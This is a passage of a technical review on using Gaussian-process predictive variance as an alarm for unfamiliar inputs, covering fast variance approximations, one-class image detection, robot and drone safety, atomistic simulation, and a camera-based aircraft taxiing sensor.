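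Some shortcuts do not guarantee a valid variance. The Nyström approximation, for example, approximates the covariances among the training values but keeps the exact covariances between training and new values. This inconsistency can make the computed variance negative.

### Random features

Random Fourier features approximate a kernel with a finite number of cosine waves of randomly chosen frequencies. Cosines don't decay with distance, so the prior variance is about right everywhere. But enough data will determine all the waves' weights, and the model's uncertainty will then be small even far from the data.

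Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2017), in *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces*, named the result "variance starvation". They approximated a one-dimensional GP with 1,000 Fourier features and gave it observations between −10 and 0.5. With 100 observations, the uncertainty outside that range was reasonable. With 1,000 it was worse, and with 5,000 it was very small compared with the predicted values, although the exact GP remained properly uncertain. Collecting more normal data therefore makes a monitor that uses this approximation less sensitive to abnormal inputs.

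There is no sharp safe limit on the number of observations. Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors*, saw the first signs of variance starvation with 2,000 features and only 1,000 observations. According to *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a good approximation often needs many more features than observations, which defeats the purpose of using them. *Gaussian Processes and Statistical Decision-making in Non-Euclidean Spaces* (2022) calls the name "variance starvation" misleading, because the same lack of flexibility can also make the error bars far too large.

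Wilson and colleagues trace the problem to using cosines for both the prior and the effect of the data. Cosines represent the prior well because it behaves the same way everywhere, but they are poor at representing the effect of data concentrated in one region. Their method draws a random function from the prior using cosines, compares it with the data, and adds a correction built from kernel functions centred on the training or inducing points. Far from those points the correction fades and the prior draw remains, so the spread across many draws returns to the prior variance. A monitor that relied on this spread would need many draws, since a variance estimated from 100 Gaussian draws has a standard error of about 14% of the true variance. *Trigonometric Quadrature Fourier Features for Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) keeps the Fourier features but chooses their frequencies systematically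 instead of at random.

### The Jena bounds

Freytag and colleagues kept every training example and simplified the reduction term instead. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of K + s²I, then

predictive variance ≤ k(x∗, x∗) − |k∗|² / λ

where |k∗|² is the sum of the squared kernel values between the new input and the training inputs. This sum needs n terms instead of n². They used the histogram intersection kernel, which compares two image histograms by adding up the smaller value in each bin. With that kernel, a lookup table prepared in advance supplies a lower bound on the sum, so the result is still an upper bound on the variance. One variance took 13 microseconds with 1,500 training images and 34 microseconds with either 10,090 or 50,050. A tighter bound, using the two largest eigenvalues separately, took 13 milliseconds, 105 milliseconds and 1.15 seconds.

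They also tested, in 1,000 tasks, whether the bounds could still distinguish images of one category from images of others. The tighter bound performed almost identically to the exact variance, and the rough one did slightly better. But each task had only 100 training images, so the detection results do not cover the large training sets for which the method saves the most time.

The following year, *Approximations of Gaussian Process Uncertainties for Visual Recognition Problems*, by Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues in the same group, removed the restriction to one kernel. It replaced K + s²I with a diagonal matrix containing the column sums of K + s²I, which works for any kernel without negative values. This cuts training to about n² operations and each variance to about n. For the earlier example with training inputs 0 and 1 and noise variance 0.01, both column sums are 1.62. The approximate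 variance is 0.15 at 0, 0.76 at 2 and 0.99 at 3, compared with exact values of 0.01, 0.55 and 0.97. The approximation is too high at all three points, but only by 0.02 at 3, the farthest from the data.

With 100 training images, the time per variance fell from 10.14 to 1.08 microseconds, excluding the kernel values. The median AUROC barely changed:

| Method | C-Pascal | Caltech-256 | ImageNet | Time per variance |
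|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact variance | 0.764 | 0.779 | 0.755 | 10.14 µs |
| Diagonal approximation | 0.759 | 0.775 | 0.765 | 1.08 µs |
| FITC | 0.749 | 0.772 | 0.759 | 0.54 µs |

Both Jena approximations are upper bounds on the exact variance, so they flag every input that it would flag at the same threshold. They can add false alarms, but an engineer can limit these by resetting the threshold on normal data.

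### Constant-time variances

Pleiss, Gardner and colleagues (2018), in *Constant-Time Predictive Distributions for Gaussian Processes*, made the cost of a variance independent of the number of training examples. Their method, LOVE (LanczOs Variance Estimates), builds on a GP whose inducing points form a regular grid. The model interpolates each input from a few nearby grid points, using a short list of weights w. The variance becomes

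k(x∗, x∗) − wᵀCw

where C depends only on the training data. C is too large to compute in full with many grid points, so LOVE uses the Lanczos algorithm, a standard way to approximate a large matrix from a few multiplications, to write C as a product of two thin matrices. They computed these once, with 50 Lanczos steps and usually 10,000 grid points.

After this preparation, LOVE was between 84 and 2,065 times faster than the same grid model without it, on datasets of 1,503 to 45,730 examples. On the four datasets small enough for an exact GP, the mean absolute error in the variance was between 0.00007 and 0.005 times the variance of the outputs. Most of these tests used ordinary held-out data. In one extrapolation test, the model was trained on 96 months of airline passenger numbers and predicted the next 48, with a variance error of 0.00013 on the same scale.

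Stopping the Lanczos algorithm early can only understate the reduction in variance, so LOVE overestimates the variance, apart from interpolation and rounding errors. The error can be large on other data. *Iterative Methods for Full-Scale Gaussian Process Approximations for Large Spatial Data* (2024) compared variances at 100,000 locations and found the Lanczos method inaccurate and an estimate based on random simulation accurate.

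### Methods in use in 2026

Inducing points, grids and random features all remain in use, alongside methods that rely on nearby data. The Vecchia approximation (1988) conditions each observation on a small set of m others. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) uses it to reduce the main matrix computation to about nm² operations. In *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression*, Allison, Maciazek and Stephenson (2026) study a simpler related method that finds the m training inputs nearest to a new input and fits an exact GP to those alone. Each prediction takes at most about m³ operations, plus the search. Their synthetic experiments used more than 100 billion samples.

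Nearest-neighbour prediction suits a monitor well. Adding data never raises a GP's variance, so predicting from only the nearest neighbours never lowers it, and an input with high variance under the full GP keeps it. Allison and colleagues prove that with enough data the prediction error hardly depends on the length scale. Like the earlier theory of misspecified kernels, this result applies only where training data accumulate around the input. Allison and colleagues also correct the variances with a single multiplier fitted on held-out data, which doesn't change how inputs rank by variance.

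The 2005 failure still occurs in new models. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) lists variance starvation as a risk of random features. In *Adaptive multi-resolution Gaussian processes*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a fast model from basis functions that are exactly zero outside a limited region, and found that such models severely underestimate uncertainty where there are no observations. Their remedy is again to add a basis function, one that is zero at every training input and grows with distance from them. This leaves the predictions unchanged, but the designer chooses how quickly the variance rises, so the alarm depends on that choice. *SIKA-GP* (2026) also uses basis functions with limited reach, to speed up GPs that take their inputs from a neural network.

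*From Kriging to Spatial AI* (2026) argues that a useful approximation has to get the predictive uncertainty right as well as the estimates. For a monitor, an engineer can test much of this with two checks that need little computation. At an input many length scales from all the data, the variance should be close to the intended kernel's prior variance. At the training inputs, it should be close to the exact GP's variance, which the engineer can compute on a small enough subset of the data.

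## 2010 to 2020: the first uses of variance as an alarm

A GP that predicts an output also gives a variance, but many monitoring problems have no output to predict. A firm that inspects steel cables, for example, may have thousands of images of intact cable and almost none of damaged cable, and only needs to know whether a new image resembles the intact ones. In 2010 researchers in Jena adapted GPs to this problem. Over the next ten years, other groups used a GP's uncertainty to decide what a robot, a drone or a simulation did next.

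### Four scores from one class

Kemmler, Rodner and Denzler (2010), in *One-Class Classification with Gaussian Processes*, gave every training image the label 1 and used a GP with a prior mean of 0. The posterior mean is then close to 1 near the training images. Far from them, it returns to 0 and the variance rises, so either quantity can serve as a score. They also tried two scores that combine the mean and variance: the probability density the model gives to the label 1 at the new input, and the mean divided by the standard deviation, which Kapoor and colleagues had used to choose images for a person to label.

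The table lists the other three scores alongside the variances from the earlier example, which has training inputs 0 and 1, length scale 1 and noise variance 0.01. The last two columns include the noise.

| New input | Mean | Variance | Density at label 1 | Mean / standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.83 | 7.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.04 | 1.69 | 5.07 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
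| 3 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

All four scores separate the inputs near the data from those far away, but they don't always rank inputs in the same order. The most familiar input in the table is 0.5 according to the mean, but 0, where there is an observation, according to the variance.

The mean resembles a kernel density estimate, which sums the kernel values between the new input and every training input. The two differ only by a constant factor if the training images are uncorrelated and free of noise. If the images are correlated, the GP gives each one less weight, so a thousand near-identical images raise the mean little more than one does.

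A kernel implicitly maps each image to a point in a high-dimensional space. The variance behaves much like a distance from the training images in that space, measured relative to their spread in each direction. An engineer who wants only the variance does not need to invent labels.

### Mean or variance?

Kemmler, Rodner and Denzler tested the scores on Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 object categories. They trained on 15 images of one category, scored its remaining images together with miscellaneous background images, and repeated this for every category with 50 random splits. With a kernel based on colour features, the average AUROC was 0.766 for the variance, 0.761 for the density, 0.755 for the ratio and 0.736 for the mean. The best result for the standard alternative, support vector data description (SVDD), which encloses the training data in the smallest sphere, was 0.746.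 With a kernel based on greyscale gradients, all four GP scores were between 0.692 and 0.696, so the choice of image features mattered more than the choice of score.

More training data sometimes made the mean worse. On the category Leopards, the mean's AUROC fell substantially once there were more than eight training images. In *Nonparametric One-class Classification with Gaussian Processes*, an extended version of the work, Kemmler, Rodner and colleagues (2013) connect this to a theoretical result that each example's influence must become more local as the number of examples grows. Their image kernel had no adjustable width, so the influence could not become more local. When they added an adjustable width, the mean's AUROC on Leopards rose above 0.9 with 100 training images.

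On a larger dataset, the mean did better than the variance, reversing the earlier order. Bodesheim, Rodner and colleagues (2012), in *Divergence-Based One-Class Classification Using Gaussian Processes*, used 1,000 ImageNet categories with 50 training images in each. The median AUROC across categories was 0.767 for the mean and 0.741 for the variance, while SVDD and a kernel density estimate both reached 0.765. AUROC varied far more between categories than between scores, with a standard deviation across categories of about 0.10 for every method.

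They also proposed a new score, which measures how closely the model reproduces the test image's label after retraining with that image labelled 1, and again with it labelled −1. Far from the data, the model reproduces either label because no nearby training images affect the prediction. Near the data, the other images pull the prediction towards 1. This score did no better on ImageNet, with medians of 0.755 and 0.757 for its two versions.

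In four smaller tasks, on iris flowers and sonar echoes, the mean performed better than the variance in three and worse in one. The 2013 paper found no significant difference between the methods on ImageNet with 100 training images and a fixed kernel width. Kemmler and colleagues concluded that neither the mean nor the variance is better in general.

None of these ImageNet detectors would make a good alarm. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images both follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.741 catches about 23% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false alarm rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.767 catches about 27%.

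The method did better on a narrower problem, finding defects in wire rope. Kemmler and colleagues trained it on 10 metres of intact rope and searched the rest. On a rope 1.3 kilometres long with conspicuous defects, the AUROC was 0.934 for the mean and 0.932 for the variance, compared with 0.847 for an earlier method that fitted a mixture of five Gaussians. On a second rope, whose defects were hard even for a human expert to see, the AUROC was 0.771 for the mean and 0.768 for the variance. Methods designed for ropes did better still.

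### Choosing a threshold and a length scale

AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold, but Kemmler, Rodner and colleagues had to choose thresholds in *Automatic Identification of Novel Bacteria using Raman Spectroscopy and Gaussian Processes*. A Raman spectrum records how a sample scatters laser light, and it differs between strains of bacteria. They trained on 5,743 spectra from 50 strains, with a separate score and threshold for each strain. They set each threshold so that 5% of the strain's training spectra would score above it. A spectrum counted as unknown only if its scores exceeded all 50 thresholds.

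The variance detected all 169 test spectra from unknown strains but raised false alarms on 41 of the 130 from known strains (31.5%). The mean raised five false alarms but detected only 27 of the unknown spectra.

Part of the gap between 5% and 31.5% probably comes from setting thresholds on the training data. This study used a noise variance of 0.01. The predictive variance at any training input is therefore below 0.01, since there is an observation at exactly that input. This bound does not apply to new spectra from the same strain. The test spectra also came from a separate set of measurements, which may have added other differences.

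Scoring each training input with a model fitted without it removes the first problem. Kemmler and colleagues did this for video in 2013, fitting one GP to each pixel's normal colours and using the mean to detect moving objects. When inputs closely resemble each other, as successive video frames do, leaving one out changes little, so separate recordings of normal operation are a better basis for a threshold.

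The length scale is harder to choose. Maximising the marginal likelihood fails when every label is 1, because a constant function fits the data perfectly and is as smooth as possible, so the likelihood keeps rising as the length scale grows. In a one-dimensional example with inputs between 0 and 1, Kemmler and colleagues found that length scales of about 0.05, 0.14 and 2.7 gave negative log likelihoods of 8.38, 0.08 and −11.23 (lower is better). The variance of a monitor fitted this way would hardly rise anywhere.

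For the bacteria, the kernel settings were averaged from GP classifiers trained to tell each known strain from the others. With all known strains treated as one class, the variance detected 160 of the 169 unknown spectra and raised 29 false alarms. The 2013 paper used somewhat different preprocessing and set the length scale to the median distance between training spectra. The variance then detected 130 and raised 31 false alarms. The mean and SVDD were much more sensitive to the length scale than the variance was, and both could perform well at a value that neither rule chose.

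### Robots that ask for help

In *Semantic Categorization of Outdoor Scenes with Uncertainty Estimates* (2012), Paul, Triebel and colleagues objected that most robotic object-recognition systems force every object into one of the classes they already know. They used a GP classifier that could report uncertainty when the training data lacked some classes.

A GP classifier places a GP on a hidden function and converts its value at each input into a class probability. If the conversion uses Φ, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, the probability of the first class is

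Φ(m / √(1 + u))

where m and u are the mean and variance of the hidden function at that input. With m = 2 and u = 0, the probability is 0.98. With the same mean and u = 8, it falls to 0.75. A support vector machine (SVM), by contrast, chooses one boundary between the classes and converts the distance from it into a probability, with no allowance for other boundaries that would fit the data almost as well.

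Grimmett, Paul and colleagues (2013), in *Knowing When We Don’t Know*, tested whether this made a difference for road signs. As the signal they used normalised entropy, which for two classes is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 when the probability p is 0 or 1, and 1 when p is 0.5. The probabilities above, 0.98 and 0.75, give entropies of about 0.16 and 0.82. High entropy does not always mean that an input is unfamiliar, because an input on the boundary between two well-known classes also has p = 0.5, even if the variance there is low.

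Classifiers trained on stop signs and signs prohibiting lorries were tested on five other types of sign. On four of these, the mean entropy of a GP with a squared exponential kernel was between 0.49 and 0.80, compared with 0.31 to 0.34 for an SVM with the same kernel. The entropy of LogitBoost, which combines many small decision trees, never exceeded 0.021. On the fifth type, the mean entropy was 0.259 for the GP and 0.255 for the SVM. An entropy of 0.26 corresponds to a probability of about 96% for one of the two known signs, although the sign shown was neither.

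They also tested traffic light detectors on images from central Paris and considered refusing any decision whose entropy was above a limit. The GP made fewer mistakes below a given limit than the other methods. But it also left more correct decisions above the limit, so the robot would more often have to ask for help or gather more data.

In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues (2016) repeated the road sign test with more methods. A random forest, which averages the votes of 500 decision trees, was often about as uncertain on unseen signs as the GPs. Of the unseen signs, the classifiers were most confident about the 70 km/h speed limit, which Grimmett and colleagues attribute to its resemblance to the sign prohibiting lorries. They acknowledge that a new class is not guaranteed to be far from the training data by the kernel's measure of distance.

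The 2016 paper also claimed that GP classifiers make better decisions, but a published correction withdrew this claim. In the test, a robot had to stop or go. The penalty was 1 for an unnecessary stop and C for failing to stop for a pedestrian, car or traffic light, with C varied from 1 to 10 million. The robot minimises its expected penalty by going only when the probability of an obstacle is below 1/(1 + C), or about 0.001 when C is 1,000. Because of a calibration setting, the SVM could not return probabilities between about 0.000001 and 0.0025. Some values that belonged in this range ended up below it, so the SVM appeared far too confident that the road was clear.

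After correcting the fault, Grimmett and colleagues found no tangible difference in decision making between the GPs and the SVMs. The GPs still tended to be somewhat more uncertain when they made mistakes, but no classifier both avoided very serious errors on all three datasets and was confident when correct. The random forest avoided such errors only by being uncertain about nearly everything.

*Driven Learning for Driving* (Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues, 2013) got a stronger result by using the uncertainty to choose which images a person would label. Its system for mapping traffic lights started with 50 images of traffic lights and 500 of background. In each round, the system classified 1,000 new images, and a person labelled up to 50 of those with an entropy above 0.97, equivalent to a probability between about 0.40 and 0.60. The system then retrained on the enlarged dataset.

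One study compared an SVM with a sparse GP classifier that bases its predictions on a selected fifth of the training data. Over 100 runs, the GP started with a worse F1 score, which counts both missed objects and false detections, but it overtook the SVM by the second round of questions and stayed ahead. Both methods learned faster from the most uncertain images than from randomly chosen ones.

This comparison alone could mean that the GP was simply a better classifier. To check, the researchers had the GP and the SVM each select images for labelling, then trained both types of classifier on each selection. Both did better when trained on the GP's selection, which supports the claim that its uncertainty identified more informative images, at least for traffic lights.

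The arrangement worked partly because the system was building a map for later use, so a person had time to label the images. A car approaching a junction cannot wait for a person to look at 50 images.

### A safe action when the model is in doubt

A flying robot needs a response it can carry out immediately. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) pairs any learning controller with a safety controller that intervenes only when needed to keep the robot safe. A GP models the disturbances, which are the forces on the robot that its simple equations of motion leave out.

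The framework uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which calculates the states from which a system can stay safe despite the worst disturbance within a given range. Suppose a drone is descending at 2 metres per second and its rotors can slow it by 4 metres per second squared. If disturbances can push it down by at most 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2² / (2 × 3), or about 0.67 metres, to stop. If disturbances can reach 3 metres per second squared, it needs 2 metres.

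A GP can supply the range of disturbances as its mean plus or minus a chosen number of standard deviations. If it predicts a downward disturbance of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the limit at two standard deviations is 1. If the standard deviation is 1.25 instead, the limit is 3, and the safety controller has to act 1.33 metres higher. This kind of design needs no fixed threshold on the variance, because greater uncertainty shrinks the safe region and the controller intervenes when the drone reaches the edge of that region.

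Fisac and colleagues also triggered an intervention when new observations reduced confidence in the calculated guarantees. This covers concept shift, which the variance does not detect. For example, if someone switches on a fan beside a hovering drone, the change appears only in the measured disturbances.

In their experiment, a quadrotor learned to fly by trial and error without crashing, even though the safety analysis modeled it as a point mass. It also retreated safely when the experimenters introduced a strong disturbance during the flight. Because the framework used both reasons to intervene, the experiment does not show that variance alone would have been enough. The second reason seems more likely to have triggered the retreat from the new disturbance.

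### Buying the true answer in atomic simulation

To simulate a material, researchers calculate the force on every atom, move the atoms accordingly over a tiny time step, and repeat. Density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-mechanical method, gives accurate forces but is slow. A learned model is much faster, but it may be wrong about arrangements of atoms that are not in its training data. This matters most for rare events, such as an atom jumping to a new site, because an ordinary training set may contain no examples.

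Vandermause and colleagues used a GP's uncertainty to determine when to collect more training data. *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events* (2019; journal version 2020) describes their software, FLARE (Fast Learning of Atomistic Rare Events). The GP predicts the forces on each atom from a description of the atom's surroundings. The program uses these predictions while the uncertainty stays below a threshold. When the uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the program runs a quantum calculation, adds the result to the training data and continues.

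A one-dimensional example shows how the calls become less frequent. Suppose the prior variance and the length scale are both 1, the calculations are noise-free, and the threshold is 0.01. The simulation runs its first calculation at 0 and moves steadily to the right. At 0.10 the variance reaches 0.01 and triggers a second calculation. The third comes only at 0.44, because the model can also estimate the function's slope from two nearby values. If the simulation then turns back, it needs no more calculations between 0 and 0.44. Atoms in a solid mostly vibrate around the same positions, so a simulation can run for a long time without a call until something unusual happens.

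If a quantum calculation takes ten minutes, a simulation of a million time steps takes 19 years. If the GP takes a tenth of a second per step and triggers 200 quantum calculations, the same simulation takes about two and a half days.

This method suits simulations of atoms because the true answer can be calculated at any point with a known amount of computation. The simulation can pause during the calculation, so the alarm has no deadline, and a false alarm wastes computing time but puts nobody in danger. The calculation also adds a data point that lowers the variance that triggered the alarm, whereas an emergency stop does not improve a car's model.

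Researchers can also test the alarm by running quantum calculations at randomly chosen steps where the variance is low, which shows how often the GP is wrong without warning.

The method was still in use in 2023, when *Stability, mechanisms and kinetics of emergence of Au surface reconstructions* applied FLARE to gold surfaces, whose top layers of atoms rearrange themselves. Each training simulation started with an empty GP, so every atom's surroundings counted as uncertain and the first step triggered a DFT calculation. The threshold was 0.01 in most cases. The program refitted the prior variance and noise settings until the 20th DFT calculation and then kept them fixed. Each refit could change how readily the fixed threshold triggered a calculation. The researchers also replaced the fitted value for the noise in the energies with 1 millielectronvolt per atom.

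FLARE can also convert a trained GP into cubic splines, which are piecewise polynomials that are very fast to evaluate. This speeds up long simulations, but splines fitted only to the forces provide no variance, so a simulation that uses them needs another way to detect unfamiliar arrangements of atoms.

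## 2019 to 2020: deciding whether to trust an aircraft's camera-based position sensor

An aircraft taxiing without a pilot has to follow the painted centerline of the runway. If it locates the line with a camera and a neural network, a wrong estimate can steer it off the pavement. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) describe a study they first presented in September 2019, in which a GP predicted the error in the network's estimate. They proposed monitoring the GP's variance at runtime and treating an abnormal rise as a sign of dataset shift. Such a monitor suits taxiing better than motorway driving because a slow aircraft on a runway can usually stop.

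### The sensor and its error

The camera sits on a wing and points towards the aircraft's nose. The network has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. It takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the distance in metres from the nose wheel to the centerline, which is negative if the aircraft is to the left. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft. Engineers call this distance the "cross-track error", but here it is called the "offset", and "error" means the network's estimate of the offset minus the true offset.

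Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) call the system TaxiNet in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement for it was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centerline.

The GP in the 2019 study predicts the network's error, which is the network's estimate minus the true offset. Suppose the network always reads 0.4 metres too high when a certain shadow crosses the runway. A GP with enough examples of that shadow would predict a mean error of 0.4 metres with a small variance, and the controller could subtract that error from the network's estimate. If the GP had no similar examples, its variance would be larger, which the controller could use as a sign that the correction is unreliable.

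### From 5,600 images to 600 training points

The data came from a commercial flight simulator, which supplied the true offset with each image. Asaadi and colleagues recorded images at one airport while software controllers, or a person with a joystick, taxied the aircraft in five kinds of weather and at four times of day. The network's training images all showed clear weather at noon.

They then ran the trained network on 5,600 images from clear and overcast noons and prepared the GP's training data in four steps:

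1. They recorded the outputs of the first fully connected layer after the network's convolutional layers. These numbers, called features, summarise what the earlier layers extracted from the image.
2. They shortened the list of features with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces them with a few weighted sums that preserve most of their variation.
3. They grouped similar images with a clustering method such as k-means and used the groups to select 600 samples.
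4. They calculated the network's error on each of the 600.

A squared exponential kernel then compared images by the distance between their shortened feature lists. The paper's variance formula appears to lack a factor, because it subtracts a column of 600 numbers from a single number. The background section gives the correct formula, in which K is here a 600-by-600 matrix. Using 600 selected samples instead of all 5,600 reduces the computation for each variance by a factor of about 87.

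The printed formula also has no noise term, so the variance is zero at every training point. Asaadi and colleagues interpret this as full confidence, since the GP has observed the error there. But PCA discards information, so two images with the same reduced features can have different errors. A noise-free GP cannot fit both errors, but adding a small noise variance would allow for the difference.

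PCA can also hide a shift in the features it discards. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 3 at noon and another has a standard deviation of 0.1. If PCA keeps a single component, that component will be almost exactly the first feature. If the second feature then jumped by 5 units in the evening, 50 times its standard deviation, the kernel values would hardly change and the predictive variance would stay low. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that PCA might exclude features with a large effect, and that markedly different images can have similar features even before PCA is applied.

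The GP's training data included overcast images, although the network's did not. Low variance therefore means that the GP has examples of the network's error on similar images, not that the network was trained on similar images. This kind of familiarity is arguably more useful for deciding whether to trust the sensor. A designer can extend it to new weather without retraining the network, but someone must first measure the true offset in that weather.

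### The probability that the error stays within a bound

A GP's forecast of the error is a Gaussian distribution, so it gives a probability for any range. If the forecast has mean m and variance u, including noise, the probability that the error lies between −b and b is

Φ((b − m) / √u) − Φ((−b − m) / √u)

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The table gives three invented cases with a bound of 1 metre.

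| Mean error (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Probability of an error within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 63% |

The probability falls in the second case because the GP's predictive variance is high, and in the third because its predicted error is close to the bound. An alarm based on variance alone would treat the first and third cases identically.

The probability can also be misleading far from the training data, where the GP's mean returns to zero and its variance to the prior variance. The prior variance is fitted to the training errors, so the forecast cannot allow for much larger ones. If the network's errors at noon have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the fitted prior standard deviation will probably be similar. For an image unlike any of the 600, the GP would then give a 99.9% probability that the error is within 1 metre, even if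 fog had made the network useless.

The variance can still provide a warning in this situation. If the predicted standard deviation is about 0.1 metres for familiar images, a rise to 0.3 metres shows that the GP lacks relevant training examples, even though 0.3 metres sounds harmless. The monitor has to compare the variance with its usual level and ignore the reassuring probability.

Asaadi and colleagues had no accuracy requirement from which to set the error bound, so they reported the distribution of predicted errors instead of a probability. They proposed the variance as a "candidate runtime monitor" that could help decide whether to trust the sensor, or even the GP itself.

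### Noon, fog and 6 pm

They tested the GP on three sets of images: noon in clear and overcast weather (excluding the 600 training samples), noon in fog, and 6 pm in clear weather.

On the noon images, 68% of the errors fell within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean and 91% fell within two, compared with about 68% and 95% for a Gaussian distribution. The GP was therefore reasonably well calibrated, but errors beyond two standard deviations were about twice as common as it predicted.

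This check provides little evidence about the monitor, because a model could pass it without distinguishing between images, by giving them all the same mean and the same suitably chosen standard deviation. The test images also came from the same environments as the 600 training samples, and images recorded moments apart during taxiing look much alike.

As evidence for the monitor, Asaadi and colleagues plotted the distribution of predicted standard deviations for each set. The distributions for fog and for 6 pm were noticeably shifted from the one for noon, which they took as an indicator of dataset shift. They compared the curves by eye, without a formal test.

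For an alarm on single images, they set the threshold at what they call the two-sigma bound of the noon distribution, presumably two standard deviations above its mean. If the predicted standard deviations followed a Gaussian distribution, about 2.3% of noon images would exceed this threshold. Whatever the distribution, at most 20% of the images used to set the threshold can exceed it, by Cantelli's inequality.

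### An alarm in familiar weather

Asaadi and colleagues plotted one drive of about 1,200 images, recorded in clear weather at noon. The variance was abnormally high for roughly the first 350 images, or 29% of the drive. The GP's training data covered clear noons, so a monitor meant to detect a change of environment should not have raised an alarm. If the familiar set consisted of the 5,000 images left over from the original 5,600, these 350 alone would give a false alarm rate of 7%.

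These alarms may not have been false, however. Some of the network's actual errors in this stretch fell outside the GP's two-sigma band, even though the band was already wide. Asaadi and colleagues concluded that neither the GP nor the network could be trusted there. The GP's performance suggests the images were unfamiliar despite the familiar weather and time of day. The airport's centerline also varied in quality and was obscured in places, so even "clear noon" images differed from one another.

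They explain that the 600 samples did not cover this part of the environment well enough. With a fixed kernel, this nearly restates the alarm, since the variance is high only when few training points are nearby. It would be more useful to know whether the 5,600 images contained suitable examples that the selection step missed. k-means tends to place most of its group centres where images are plentiful, so it can leave a rare stretch of runway with few samples. Selecting each new sample where the current variance is highest, much as FLARE did for its quantum calculations, would have covered that stretch early.

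Adding such samples would certainly lower the variance. A proper test of the explanation would be whether the errors then fell inside the band.

Engineers sometimes suppress false alarms by acting only after several alarms in a row. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models a guard for the same kind of taxiing system that aborts after a set number of consecutive failed checks. If each image had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, requiring three in a row would reduce the chance of a false stop at any given image to about 0.01%. But the 350 high-variance images came in an unbroken run, so this rule would only have delayed the stop by two images.

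Waiting also takes time that the aircraft may not have. The 2019 study reports no detection delay, so readers cannot tell how far an aircraft would travel into fog before the alarm. It also reports no false alarm rate or AUROC.

Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021) later reported the kind of figures that were missing, using a related method. In *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, they trained a version of TaxiNet on clear images from 9 am and treated cloudy, afternoon and evening images as OOD. Their score measures how much the network's output could change if its weights moved in directions that the training data leave undetermined. The formula has the same form as GP predictive variance, a prior term minus a reduction due to the data, although the method is not a GP.

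The score reached an AUROC of 0.995 at 18 milliseconds per image. A version restricted to the last layers reached 1.000 in 7 milliseconds, and an older method called local ensembles reached 0.842. In a test on clear images from the whole day, the score was also very good at identifying those on which the network made large errors. These results show that epistemic uncertainty can separate lighting and weather conditions on this task. They do not give a false alarm rate for the 2019 GP, which used different features and training data.

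### From the sensor to the aircraft

An aircraft with an accurate sensor can still stray from the centerline if the controller steers badly. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) therefore focus on the probability that the true offset is less than 2 metres, now and over the next few moments.

The model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same variables at each time step and links each step to the next. It divides the true offset into nine ranges, seven within 2 metres of the centerline and one beyond that on each side. At every step it updates the probability of each range from the previous probabilities, the neural network's previous estimates of offset and heading, and the current camera image. It includes the previous estimates because the controller has already acted on them.

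Another variable, D, records whether a monitor has classified the image as OOD. If it has, the model does not use the image to estimate the aircraft's position. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres, and the new image is 11 times as likely if the aircraft is within that distance as if it is not. The odds rise from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1, so the probability becomes 99%. If D marks the image as OOD, the probability stays at 90%, and it will usually fall over the next steps unless usable images arrive. The paper describes how the model uses D but not how the monitor sets it.

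Asaadi and colleagues first used the GP from 2019 to predict the neural network's error from the image. They added this prediction to the network's estimate to get a distribution for the true offset. They found that this took too much computation, so they replaced the GP with 280 decision trees, which they trained to estimate the probability of each offset range directly from an image.

They attribute the amount of computation to the high dimension of images. The number of images probably mattered too, because they now had about 37,000, and computing an exact variance would take about 1.4 billion operations. Inducing points or nearest neighbours would have reduced the number of operations.

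The GP was attractive as a monitor because its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, and its replacement lacks this property. A decision tree sorts an image into an end group through a series of yes-or-no tests, then returns the proportions of offsets among the training images in that group. Even a completely black image ends up in a group and receives that group's proportions. Disagreement among the trees can increase the uncertainty, as it did for the random forest on unseen road signs, but nothing makes the uncertainty grow with distance from the data. The system therefore relies on D to recognise unfamiliar images.

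### Stop, slow down or continue

The model predicts six steps of 0.33 seconds ahead, about two seconds in total. Asaadi and colleagues based this horizon on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after its offset exceeded 2 metres. A monitor that took longer than that to detect a failure would be too late to keep the aircraft on the runway.

They decided that assurance was insufficient when the probability of an offset of 2 metres or more reached 30%. They chose this limit by engineering judgement, as a compromise between leaving the runway and stopping too often. Under the rule used for the stop-or-go robot in the previous section, a 30% limit implies that a missed violation is only about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. That ratio may be reasonable for a 2-metre offset, which is not yet an accident, but it would be far too low for leaving the runway.

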